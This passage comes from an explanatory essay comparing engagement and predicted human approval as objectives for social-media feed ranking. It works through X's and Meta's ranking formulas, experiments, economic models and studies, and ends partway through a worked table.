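# What should content-ranking systems optimise? Engagement versus predicted human approval

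## How a feed is ranked and where its objective enters

A recommender system is software that picks items for a particular person from a stock too large to look through, and puts them in order. Such systems produce the Facebook feed, the For You timeline on X (formerly Twitter) and the suggestions beside a YouTube video. *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, a help page for X users, puts the number of posts at roughly 500 million a day, from which the software has to pick a handful.

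A ranking program needs a number to order posts by. Its objective is the quantity that engineers build it to maximise. On most large platforms, the objective consists mainly of predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded behaviour towards an item, such as clicking, replying, sharing or watching. A rival proposal is to predict approval instead, or as well. Approval means a person's judgement that showing them an item was a good choice.

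Ranking by something close to predicted human approval came before ranking by engagement. Stray (2021) recounts in *Beyond Engagement* that GroupLens, a mid-1990s recommender for the discussion forum Usenet, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke and tried to predict which other posts each reader would rate highly. Netflix began in the same way, with star ratings. But it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to things people did anyway, like clicking a headline or buying a product.

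### From a pool of posts to an ordered list

Meta, which owns Facebook, describes its present ranking system in some detail on an undated page of its transparency site. On 13 August 2026, X went further and published the code that ranks and filters its For You feed. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reprints a TechCrunch report, the release includes the parameters that weight different signals.

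Both systems start by gathering candidate posts. For posts from a user's own connections, Meta collects everything recent from friends, followed Pages and joined Groups, except what it has flagged as breaking its rules. X draws on the accounts a person follows and a search through posts from everyone else. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's account of reading the August code with help from an AI tool, estimates the pool at a few thousand posts per request. X keeps 50 of them after scoring and shows 35, with the other 15 held to replace posts that later checks remove.

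Recommender systems narrow the pool of items in stages because they must respond quickly. Zou and Sun (2025) point out in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* that a method taking minutes to return results is useless in a live product, however good the results. Industrial systems therefore make a rough first cut and carefully rank only the items that remain.

For each remaining candidate, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions. It learns from logs of who saw which post and whether they liked it, replied to it or scrolled past. If the model is accurate, users like the post in about five of every hundred cases where it predicts a 0.05 probability of a like. Meta says it uses thousands of signals, including the battery level of the user's device, and more than 100 prediction models. On X, a single neural network called Phoenix, based on the Grok language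 model, makes about sixty predictions per post. Some of these are for negative reactions, such as muting, blocking and reporting.

### The score

Sixty predictions do not yet make an order. The usual way to get one is to multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

In a hypothetical example, a ranking system gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a share 5, and it has three candidates for one user.

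| Post | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Share (weight 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an angry political post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| B, a friend's news | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C, a long explainer | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Post A scores 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.75, Post B scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.50, and Post C scores 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.23. The angry post (A) ranks first, with four fifths of its score coming from replies, although the user is six times as likely to like the friend's news (B).

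That result depends on the reply weight, which a person chose. With the other two weights fixed, Post A ranks higher if a reply counts for more than 3.75, and Post B ranks higher if it counts for less. The predictions are the same in both cases. The platform can check those predictions against logs of what users did, but it can't use the logs to check whether a reply is worth ten likes. The objective enters the system through the choice of what to predict and how much weight to give each prediction.

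The list of actions in the formula matters as much as their weights. Post C doesn't rank first at any reply weight of zero or more. Someone who reads the explainer to the end, learns something and closes the app hasn't liked, replied or shared, and the formula has no term for their satisfaction. A system that also predicted approval might order the same three posts quite differently.

The weights in X's published code have the same form but a wider range. A like carries a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply, quote or share by direct message 5 each, and copying a post's link 20. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives the negative weights as −31 for a block, −43 for a tap on "not interested", about −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

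*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the report weight multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports other people have made. The claim that spread after the release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is therefore mistaken. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report takes 0.234 off the score, about as much as a 47 per cent chance of a like adds.

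X's published code also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people whom the viewer follows and who follow back. In the invented example, the same fourfold increase would give the friend's news a reply weight of 40 and a score of 1.10, well ahead of the angry post. Replies would still count for more than likes, but replies to friends would count for much more than replies to strangers.

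After computing the sum, platforms adjust the scores and the order of posts. X multiplies the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625 and that of the third by about 0.44, with the multiplier never going below 0.25. It also cuts the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by a quarter. Meta avoids showing several posts from one Page or Group in a row, then mixes in recommended posts and advertisements. Rules like these exist because the formula rates each post on its own, and ten posts on one subject may each score highly but still make a poor feed.

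It is less certain how closely the published numbers describe the live service. X released an earlier version of the code in 2026, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that it left unclear how the system weighed content. Researchers made a similar complaint in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release clears up much of this. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports X's statement that outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix themselves, which is evidence that the code works but not that X runs it with these settings. X also withheld some parts, including the systems that use Grok to predict rule-breaking, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The August figures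 are best read as a snapshot, because platforms adjust their weights frequently, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* observes in its commentary on the formula Twitter released in 2023.

### Testing a change

Suppose an engineer thinks the reply weight in the example is too high and wants to cut it from 10 to 3. Post A would then score 0.33 and Post B 0.36, so the friend's news would move to the top. The engineer can't use the score to judge whether this is an improvement, because changing the weight changes how the score is calculated.

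Companies test a new ranking with a randomised experiment, which the industry calls an A/B test. They randomly assign some users to the new ranking and others to the old one, then compare the two groups. Because assignment is random, the groups should not differ in any other way on average, so a gap too large for chance can be attributed to the new ranking. Zou and Sun treat these tests as the dividing line between academic and industrial work. Academic researchers can show that a model predicts clicks more accurately on an old dataset, but a company wants to know how the new feed changes revenue or use among real people. Their survey includes only papers that validated a method in a live test. They add that at industrial scale, a one per cent improvement can be worth a great deal of money.

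An A/B test of the lower reply weight could well give different results depending on what it measures. Replies would probably fall, since the ranking would favour them less. Time spent could go either way. Retention, meaning whether users keep coming back over weeks and months, might still rise, but a two-week test would hardly show it. *Better Feeds* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) therefore recommends that platforms run "holdout" experiments, which exempt a group of users from design changes for twelve months or more. Even a long test would miss how producers (anyone who makes content and wants it ranked highly) respond if it covered only a small group of users, because producers have little reason to change what they make until the new weights apply to most of their audience.

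### Objective, metric and purpose

People who say that a platform "optimises for engagement" may mean that engagement is the ranker's objective, the metric the company uses to judge changes, or the purpose that both should serve. In arguments about feeds, people often switch between these meanings.

The objective is the score that software computes for every candidate post, thousands of times in a single visit. The metric is a figure for a whole group of users in an experiment, such as days of use per month, which managers consider when deciding whether to keep a change. The purpose is not part of any computation. Meta describes its purpose as making Facebook valuable to people in the long term, not just when they see a post. The same company can also have a more commercial purpose. Zou and Sun write that on news and music services, recommendations build loyalty and lengthen visits, and longer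 visits bring in money from memberships and advertising.

Keeping the three apart matters for the approval proposal because approval can enter at more than one point. A company might add predicted approval to the score but still judge every change by retention. Approval would then count only as far as it brought people back, since any weight on it that reduced retention would fail the test. Another company might leave the score as a sum of predicted clicks and replies, but adjust the weights until users in the test group gave better answers to a survey. Approval would then influence the ranking without appearing in the formula, so someone reading the code couldn't tell from it alone which company cared more about what its users thought.

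### Preferences, approval and proxies

Engagement and approval draw on different kinds of evidence about what people want. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. If someone watches short videos until one in the morning, an observer might infer that they prefer short videos. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and the same viewer may say they would rather have stopped at eleven.

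Approval is a stated preference about the ranking itself, which is different from enjoying the item. A reader can find a report of a massacre horrible and still be glad that the feed showed it to them. They can also laugh at a tenth cat video and think that showing it was a poor choice.

Some signals fall between the two sorts. A tap on "not interested" is recorded behaviour, but it is also a comment on the feed, and X gives it a heavy negative weight. Few users give such feedback, though. In Stray's report on a workshop, companies that run recommenders said that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust a control.

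Platforms also use item-level surveys, which ask a user a short question about one item in the feed. Facebook's survey asks whether a post was "worth your time". Meta trains a model on the answers and uses it to estimate what people would say about other posts. This is close to predicted approval, which is a model's estimate of the approval an item would get from people who weren't asked. Facebook already uses the estimate to rank posts, though apparently not as one of the main terms. Meta groups its models by how well they can tell whether a post will be valuable, and the "worth your time" model falls below the first group, which consists mostly of models that predict behaviour such as clicking, sharing and watching.

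All of these quantities are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for the quantity that matters. Stray gives the example of early news recommenders, whose designers wanted to find articles of value to the reader but measured clicks on headlines. A click is some evidence of interest, but Stray attributes clickbait entirely to the difference between clicks and value.

Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to fail once someone makes it the target, because optimisation favours whatever raises the proxy, including things that do nothing for the quantity behind it. This applies to predicted approval too, which is a model's estimate of a survey answer that is itself a proxy for a person's judgement. The law alone therefore gives no reason to prefer predicted approval to predicted replies. Which is better depends on how far each drifts from what people value once a ranking system, and everyone who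 wants to rank well on it, starts pushing it upwards.

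## Engagement as the objective: the argument for it and the objections

The argument for ranking by engagement starts from the claim that people engage with what they value. Engagement is also plentiful and easy to record. Feeds that rank by it keep users for longer than unranked feeds do, and people who go on using a service for years are presumably getting something they want from it. If all of this is true, a platform can serve its users by maximising predicted engagement, without asking them what they value.

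Engineers have practical reasons to like the argument too. Whether a user will click on a post is a well-defined question that they can answer from the next day's logs. It is much harder to determine whether an article is any good, and some engineers think it paternalistic for a platform to try. Publishing and film also rank by popularity, in bestseller lists and box-office charts.

### Plentiful data, mostly about quick reactions

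Few people dispute that engagement is easy to record. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, note that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than platforms collect by observing behaviour. The amount of data matters because a ranking model predicts largely from past rates: how often this user has engaged with similar posts, and how often other users have engaged with this one. Someone who scrolls past 200 posts a day supplies 200 examples daily but might answer only one survey question a month.

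Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast, emotional responses are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less between people. A model trained on logs of behaviour will therefore learn mostly about reactions. Lerman draws on existing psychology and presents no new data, so the size of the effect is unknown. If she is right, though, collecting more logs won't fix the problem, because more data would reduce the random error in a platform's predictions but not their bias towards reactions.

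### How much longer people stay

A former industry insider estimated in 2023 that ranking a feed by engagement, rather than leaving it unranked, typically increases long-term daily users by 1 to 9 per cent and time spent by 10 to 99 per cent. On a platform with 100 million daily users, even a 1 per cent gain means a million more daily users. Switching a whole platform to engagement ranking would have a larger effect, because each user who stays gives their friends a reason to stay.

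Public evidence also suggests that ranking increases the time people spend on a platform. In 2020 Meta gave some users a chronological feed for three months, and they spent about 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram than users with the normal feed. Guess and colleagues, who published the results in 2023, did not report the effect on daily users. In an internal Facebook test from 2018, time spent fell by only 3 per cent in ten days, but it was still falling when analysts wrote up the result, so short tests probably understate the effect of ranking.

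All of these experiments compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. They are good evidence that people use a feed more when software ranks it, but they don't test whether engagement is a better objective than approval, because no group received a feed ranked by approval. The ranked feeds also included penalties for spam, misleading headlines and other material that engagement alone would have pushed up, so the penalties may account for part of the increase in use.

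The insider's main point was that platforms care about engagement as a means to retention. Teams often have targets for short-term engagement, mainly because it is easier to measure, but executives would give up a good deal of it for more daily users. Listed companies commonly report how many active users they have, and the insider knew of none that reports total engagement. This account fits YouTube's switch in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising viewing time, which reduced clicks in the short term and improved retention in the long term. However, a comment or a like makes the service more attractive to other people, so platforms will accept slightly lower retention in a test group if its members interact more.

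### Why clickbait hurts retention and hostility often doesn't

If retention is the real aim, it matters which properties of a post correlate with it. The insider described these relationships using covariances. Two properties have a positive covariance when posts high in one tend to be high in the other, and a negative covariance when posts high in one tend to be low in the other.

Besides predicted engagement and stated preference, the account uses three properties. Retentiveness is how much seeing a post adds to a person's long-run use of the platform. Nobody can observe this directly, so companies have to infer it from experiments. Quality is some objective measure of the post, such as whether its headline is misleading. Sensitivity covers nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics.

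| | Retentiveness | Engagement | Quality | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | + | | | |
| Quality | + | − | | |
| Sensitivity | 0 | + | 0 | |
| Stated preference | + | + | 0 | + |

Engagement and quality both correlate with retention but tend not to correlate with each other. This is possible because they capture different reasons for coming back. A reader clicks before reading, so the click can reflect how intriguing a headline is but not whether it is true. Any disappointment with the article comes after the click and affects whether the reader returns.

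The covariances also imply how much weight each property deserves. If every property has a variance of 1 and they are jointly normal, the best prediction of retentiveness from engagement and quality uses these weights:

weight on engagement = (ρₑ − γρ_q) / (1 − γ²)

weight on quality = (ρ_q − γρₑ) / (1 − γ²)

Here ρₑ is the covariance of engagement with retentiveness, ρ_q is that of quality with retentiveness, and γ is the covariance between engagement and quality. With invented values of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3, engagement gets a weight of 0.51 and quality 0.35. If engagement and quality were uncorrelated, the weights would be 0.4 and 0.2. The negative covariance gives quality a larger share of the total weight because highly engaging posts tend to lack quality, and a ranker that ignores quality will keep selecting posts that disappoint users.

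The same formula applies to predicted approval, which usually overlaps with engagement. If the covariance between them is 0.6 and engagement's covariance with retentiveness is again 0.4, approval should get a positive weight only if its covariance with retentiveness exceeds 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Below that, higher approval gives no reason to expect better retention once engagement is accounted for. In the insider's experience, adding a term for user preference tends to raise retention.

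A platform that cares only about retention thus has good reason to penalise clickbait, and Facebook found in most of its experiments that doing so kept users for longer. Such a platform has much less reason to penalise hostility, because sensitive posts attract engagement and demoting them often reduced retention. Platforms demote them anyway, partly out of a sense of duty and partly because advertisers, app stores and regulators object to them.

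These signs are one practitioner's summary of mostly unpublished experiments, and they will vary between companies. The negative link between engagement and quality may also be partly an artefact of ranking. A ranker that already penalises poor posts will show only those with very high engagement, so engagement and quality would look negatively related among the posts people see even if they were unrelated in the full pool.

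### Watching more than one wants to

Kleinberg and colleagues dispute the claim that people engage with what they value. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping someone would take them away.

Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and it decides whether to visit the platform at all. Kleinberg and colleagues count only System 2's preferences as what the user really wants. The model has four parameters:

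- v̄ is the average value of an item to System 2, for as long as it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that System 2 still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call it the span of the content.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to System 1, in which case the user moves on to the next one without thinking. They call this moreishness.

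A visit has two phases. While System 2 is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. Once System 2 has had enough, it can leave only when System 1 lets go, so the user sees another p/(1 − p) items on average, gains nothing from them and loses W each time. Adding the phases gives the expected length of a session, T, and its expected net value to the user, S:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

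S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, System 2 foresees this and the user stays away.

Suppose v̄ is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. With no moreishness, the user sees five items, gains 2 from each and leaves with a net value of 10. The platform then tries different content.

| Content | p | q | Items seen | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
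| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Longer span | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 18 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the session from five items to nine. One nearly doubles the user's benefit from the session and the other cuts it by two fifths, but the platform can't tell them apart by session length. If it keeps increasing moreishness because longer sessions look like an improvement, sessions will grow until p reaches about 0.91, when the user sees 15 items and gains nothing. If p rises further, the user quits altogether.

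However, moreish content is often better content too. If v̄ rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, and q and W stay the same, the user's net value rises until p is about 0.55 and then falls. Session length keeps rising until p is about 0.94, by which point net value is zero. Increasing engagement by raising p therefore benefits the user only until p reaches about 0.55.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the engagement-maximising content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span with less value per item, like a series of instructional videos that takes an hour to explain what one short video could. Engagement is therefore a good guide when no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. They also put a limit on the loss. If p never exceeds 0.05, value per item stays within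 0.1 of 3, and the best content holds people for five items, maximising engagement reduces the user's net value by at most about 1.2, out of around 10. A library of cookery lessons might meet those conditions, but a feed that mixes friends' news, celebrity gossip and political quarrels probably doesn't.

The model shows that engagement can diverge from value even when the platform cares only about its users' good. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody has measured p or q on a real feed. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* provides some direct evidence by comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the "actual" recommendations and enjoyed them more, but they didn't feel better off and were less willing to pay for the service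 or use it again. This fits the two-self model well, except that the model gives System 1's pleasures no value, and enjoyment is worth something.

### What it means that people come back

Defenders of engagement can answer that retention deals with the problem, because in the model users who get nothing from a platform leave it.

The model partly supports this. Suppose people differ in how good their alternatives are, with W spread evenly between 0 and 3. When p is 0, everyone visits and sees five items. When p is 0.8, visitors see nine items, but only 56 per cent of people visit. At 0.9, they see 14, and only 36 per cent visit. A platform that measured only how long visitors stay would consider this a success, even though a count of active users would show a large loss. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend comparing these two measures to detect junk content, and the difference between them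 is a good reason for companies to judge changes by retention.

But the comparison detects only the people who leave. Someone whose W is 1 keeps visiting when their net value falls from 10 to 1, and counts as retained in both cases. Retention shows that people expect a visit to be better than their alternatives, but those alternatives may be poor. The platform can also make them worse. If a running club moves all its announcements to Facebook, its members will be on Facebook every day however bad the feed is.

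The model also depends on people knowing roughly how a visit will turn out. If they habitually underestimate how long they will stay, they will keep returning to sessions that leave them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave up social media for a time and seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier. A platform that measures retention would count such people as satisfied users. Their return is some evidence that the feed serves them, but weak evidence about whether a different feed would serve them better.

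### What X's feed amplifies

In August 2026, news reports described X's feed as serving people what they hate, and Democrats most of all. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) identifies the paper behind these reports as *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). The paper is the most direct test so far of whether an engagement-driven feed reflects what its users say they care about.

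Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the 19 basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, caring and security. They also installed a browser extension that collected two feeds: "Following", which holds posts from accounts they had chosen, and the ranked "For You" feed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then work out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

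Posts about rule-following, security and tradition did well, while posts about caring for other people and protecting nature did badly. The coefficients for these two clusters of values in the statistical model were 0.133 and −0.054.

Epstein and colleagues compared this with what people said they valued, using rank correlations, which run from 1 when two lists are in the same order to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the ranking amplified. So people chose accounts that broadly suited them, and X then picked from those accounts the posts that suited them slightly less.

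The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second, preregistered study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The difference between the parties therefore looks reliable, but the evidence that the feed works against Republicans' values looks weak.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the correlation for replies was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to posts to object to them, the system would learn to show them more such posts, and they would reply to those too.

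This explanation is plausible, but the data only weakly support it. Of the 961 engagements the researchers recorded from 149 people, 6.8 per cent were replies, which would be about 65. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. Summaries of the paper have made stronger claims. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper found the opposite for likes and reposts.

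The study weakens the claim that engagement in general reveals what people value, but it is stronger evidence against treating all engagement alike. A platform could respond by reducing the weight on replies and keeping engagement as its objective. X has changed its weights since the researchers collected their data, though a reply still counts for much more than a like. The study also doesn't measure approval. Its method would score a report of cruelty as misaligned for someone who cares deeply about kindness, even if they were glad to have seen it.

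### When the ranking shapes the evidence

Engagement also depends on the ranking, which the argument so far has left out. People can engage only with what they see, and the ranking decides what they see. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which participants rated songs by unknown artists in a list ordered by earlier downloads. Songs that got ahead early stayed ahead, and different songs got ahead each time the researchers ran the experiment. People's opinions of a song when they heard it without the rankings were a poor guide to how popular it became. A platform that treated those downloads as preferences would have been measuring the effect of its own ranking.

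*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models how this works for political news. People want to know some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and each news item is a certain distance from the truth. Users arrive one after another, see the items in order of popularity, and click on one. They prefer items higher in the list and usually those that favour their own side. If each place in the list makes an item 1.5 times as likely to get a click as the place below, an item four places higher than an otherwise identical one is about five times as likely to get a click.

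After reading, some users like or share the item if it is close to their own opinion. Germano and colleagues assume, based on studies of who shares political news, that users with extreme opinions do this more often than moderates. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a like or share adds a further amount, η, which the platform chooses. The next user sees the updated list.

If 1 in 100 readers would share a moderate article and 5 in 100 an extreme one, both gain popularity at the same rate when η is 0. When η is 10, the expected gain per reader is 1.1 for the moderate article and 1.5 for the extreme one. When η is 100, the gains are 2 and 6, before counting the extra clicks from a higher ranking. Moderates, who share little, end up reading what people with extreme views have shared. In Germano and colleagues' simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between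 what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6, and the distance between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a platform optimising for engagement would want a high η.

The result depends on who shares. If moderates and extremists are equally likely to share, a higher η brings people closer to the truth and to each other, because more people hold opinions near the middle and their shares outnumber those of extremists. Germano and colleagues think this is roughly true of sport and entertainment. If so, engagement would be a reasonable objective for football highlights and a poor one for election news, even on the same platform.

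They also looked for the effect in surveys from before and after 2018, when Facebook increased the weight of interactions such as shares. In Italy, people who formed their political opinions online became 4.6 percentage points more likely, relative to others, to place themselves outside the political centre. The average for the whole sample was 36 per cent. In the United States, the increase for Facebook users relative to users of other social media was about 7 points, and the average was 19 per cent. Hostility towards opposing parties also rose in Italy, by about 0.12 standard deviations according to their table (the 0.9 in their text appears to be an error).

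These surveys are weak evidence on their own. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook, so the researchers relied on internet use as a proxy. Italy's general election in March 2018 could also have affected the results, but they hold when the researchers exclude the months before it. Most randomised experiments have not found the same thing. Meta's three-month test of chronological feeds left political attitudes unchanged. In a seven-week experiment on X, switching people to the algorithmic feed made some of their opinions more conservative but did not make them more hostile to the other party.

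Germano and colleagues reply that such experiments change the feed for only a few people, and so miss effects that spread through the whole population. This is a fair point about their own model, where one user's shares alter the next user's list. Effects may also outlast the feed that caused them. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effects of switching it on, possibly because people kept following accounts the algorithm had suggested. If so, even a chronological feed partly reflects earlier ranking, and comparisons with it will understate the effects of ranking.

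### People may want to be provoked

Defenders of engagement can argue that many people, even after thinking it over, would keep the posts that make them angry, though critics tend to assume otherwise. Someone who argues with a stranger about abortion may enjoy it or regard it as a duty. They may also want to know what the other side is saying because they find it alarming. On this view, the Democrats in the X study were replying to posts they thought deserved an answer, rather than falling victim to a feedback loop.

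Platforms' own surveys give defenders of engagement some support. When companies asked users directly about sensitive content, the answers were often fairly positive, to the companies' disappointment. People also often rated misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Defenders also argue that surveys with less favourable results may be unreliable, because people asked what they ought to see may give a respectable answer. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Its young participants distinguished clearly between posts that draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. But they were arranging feeds for fictional personas, and people may well choose more wholesome reading for others than for themselves.

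The evidence against optimising for engagement is also fairly direct, at least for politics. In the 2023 Twitter audit *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall but were less likely to prefer the political tweets it selected. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 people in which users set their own weights on Schwartz's values, and the resulting feeds differed greatly from engagement-driven ones. Neither study settles what people want on reflection, because an answer given straight after reading a tweet may be as hasty as a click, and choosing settings in a study is very different from living with them.

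Researchers could get better evidence by asking people about the same provocative posts at the time and again a week later, then comparing the answers with what people did. If most of those who replied in anger were still glad to have seen the post, a high weight on replies would reasonably reflect their wishes. If most were sorry, the critics would be right about replies, regardless of retention. The later question would need to be about specific posts the person had seen, since general questions about an ideal feed encourage people to give answers that sound respectable.

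The two-self model suggests a test that doesn't rely on what people say. A platform could insert pauses at random points in the feed. People who still want more will scroll past them, while those kept there only by System 1 will tend to leave. If many more people leave at pauses after political quarrels than at pauses after friends' news, the quarrels are holding people who had already had enough. If people carry on arguing at the same rate, defenders of engagement have a strong case. A longer test would give users a switch that removes provocative posts, set its starting position at random so that inertia doesn't decide the result, and leave it in place for a year. If people turned the posts back on after months without them, it would be hard to dismiss that choice as an impulse.

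## Predicted approval as the objective, step by step

On 1 December 2016 Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, published the blog post "Optimizing the news feed". He proposed that companies such as Facebook survey users in detail about what they want to see and optimise explicitly for the answers.

Facebook was already using survey answers more loosely. Its *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) gives the aim as delivering the types of stories each person most wants to see, judging by feedback. Digiday's timeline of changes to the feed, *'Showing people what they want'*, describes a decision to rank stories by "qualitative feedback" as well as engagement. Facebook reasoned that the best feed combines what people say they like with what the data suggests they like.

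In an online discussion of Christiano's post, one reader listed what the proposal seemed to add. The system would learn end to end, from raw data to final score, and its only target would be the preferences users have on reflection, with no term for engagement or advertising revenue. It might also predict each person's own preferences, whereas Facebook appeared to rely on the average preferences of surveyed users.

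Christiano described the idea as in some sense formalising what Facebook already did when it surveyed users and then made ad hoc corrections, such as demoting posts that beg for likes. For each correction, an engineer has to notice what people dislike and write a rule against it. A model trained on the survey answers can learn any pattern that predicts a negative answer, including patterns no engineer has thought of. The drawback is that the model may use these patterns without an engineer having checked them.

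### The training loop

A system that ranks by predicted approval repeats five steps:

1. Take a small random sample of impressions. An impression is one showing of one post to one user.
2. Ask those users for a judgement, such as whether they are glad the feed showed them the post.
3. Train a model to predict the answer from facts about the post, the user and the user's behaviour.
4. Use the model to score every candidate post for every user, including the great majority of users whom nobody has asked.
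5. Keep sampling, and retrain the model on the new answers.

The fifth step is needed because the new ranking changes what people see. If the first model overrates inspirational quotations, the feed will fill up with them and people will tire of them, but only fresh answers will reveal the mistake. The sample also needs some posts that the model rates poorly. If the feed never shows those posts, people can't report that some were good, and the model will keep underrating them.

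Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, runs a loop much like this one. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small panel under some videos with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". The panel appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. By then people have seen enough to judge, but Kuaishou collects no answers about videos that people swipe away at once.

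Kuaishou asks viewers about the video rather than the decision to show it, so their answers only approximate what Christiano wanted to measure. Viewers also answer immediately, so a model trained on their quick taps predicts those quick reactions rather than the reflective preferences its designers may have hoped to learn about.

### Behaviour stays in, but the label changes

Every training example for a ranking model consists of inputs, which the model uses to make its prediction, and a label, which is the result it tries to predict. Moving from engagement to approval changes only the label, so the model can still use what people do as an input.

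For the satisfied but silent reader of the long explainer (Post C), the inputs include the article's length and subject, and how often they finish long articles. An engagement model's labels are all "no", but an approval model's label is "yes" if the reader says they were glad to see the article.

Changing the label also changes how the system treats replies. An approval model uses the answers, rather than a hand-picked weight, to estimate how a tendency to reply relates to approval, and that relationship can vary. People who often reply to a friend's posts may nearly always be glad to see them, while people who often reply to strangers about politics may regret it half the time.

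The software ranks a post before the user has seen it, so it can use only the user's past behaviour, not their response to that post. That response is available by the time engineers train the next version of the model, and Li and colleagues describe earlier systems that use it to fill in missing survey answers. A first model learns how signals such as viewing time and likes relate to survey answers, then estimates the answers for views that had no survey. The ranking model trains on those estimates. This turns thousands of labels into millions, but it adds no new evidence about approval, and any error in the first model passes into all the labels it fills in.

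A model's training label is a much better guide to its objective than its name, because some systems that predict "satisfaction" don't use judgements at all. *SaFRO* (2026), which describes a method for ranking short-video search results, trains a satisfaction model on whether users rephrased their query and whether they came back. A rephrased query gives a satisfaction of zero, which is a sensible measure of a failed search but still a revealed preference. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) comes closer to approval. It also predicts satisfaction from behaviour, but attaches a variance to each prediction because clicks and viewing time often conflict, and compares the results with questionnaires.

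### The same three posts, rescored

Suppose an approval model gives the angry political post (A) a 0.25 probability of approval, the friend's news (B) 0.70 and the long explainer (C) 0.60. Ranking by approval alone gives the order B, C, A, which moves the explainer from last place to second.

A cautious company would probably add approval to the existing score with some weight, k:

score = engagement score + k × predicted approval

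TikTok uses a formula of this kind. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts how users would answer short in-feed surveys. The ranking system multiplies each predicted answer by a weight and adds the results to the scores for likes, follows and other actions.

With the engagement scores from before, the three posts come out as follows.

| Post | Engagement score | Predicted approval | Score at k = 0.5 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 |
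|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an angry political post | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| B, a friend's news | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| C, a long explainer | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.43 |

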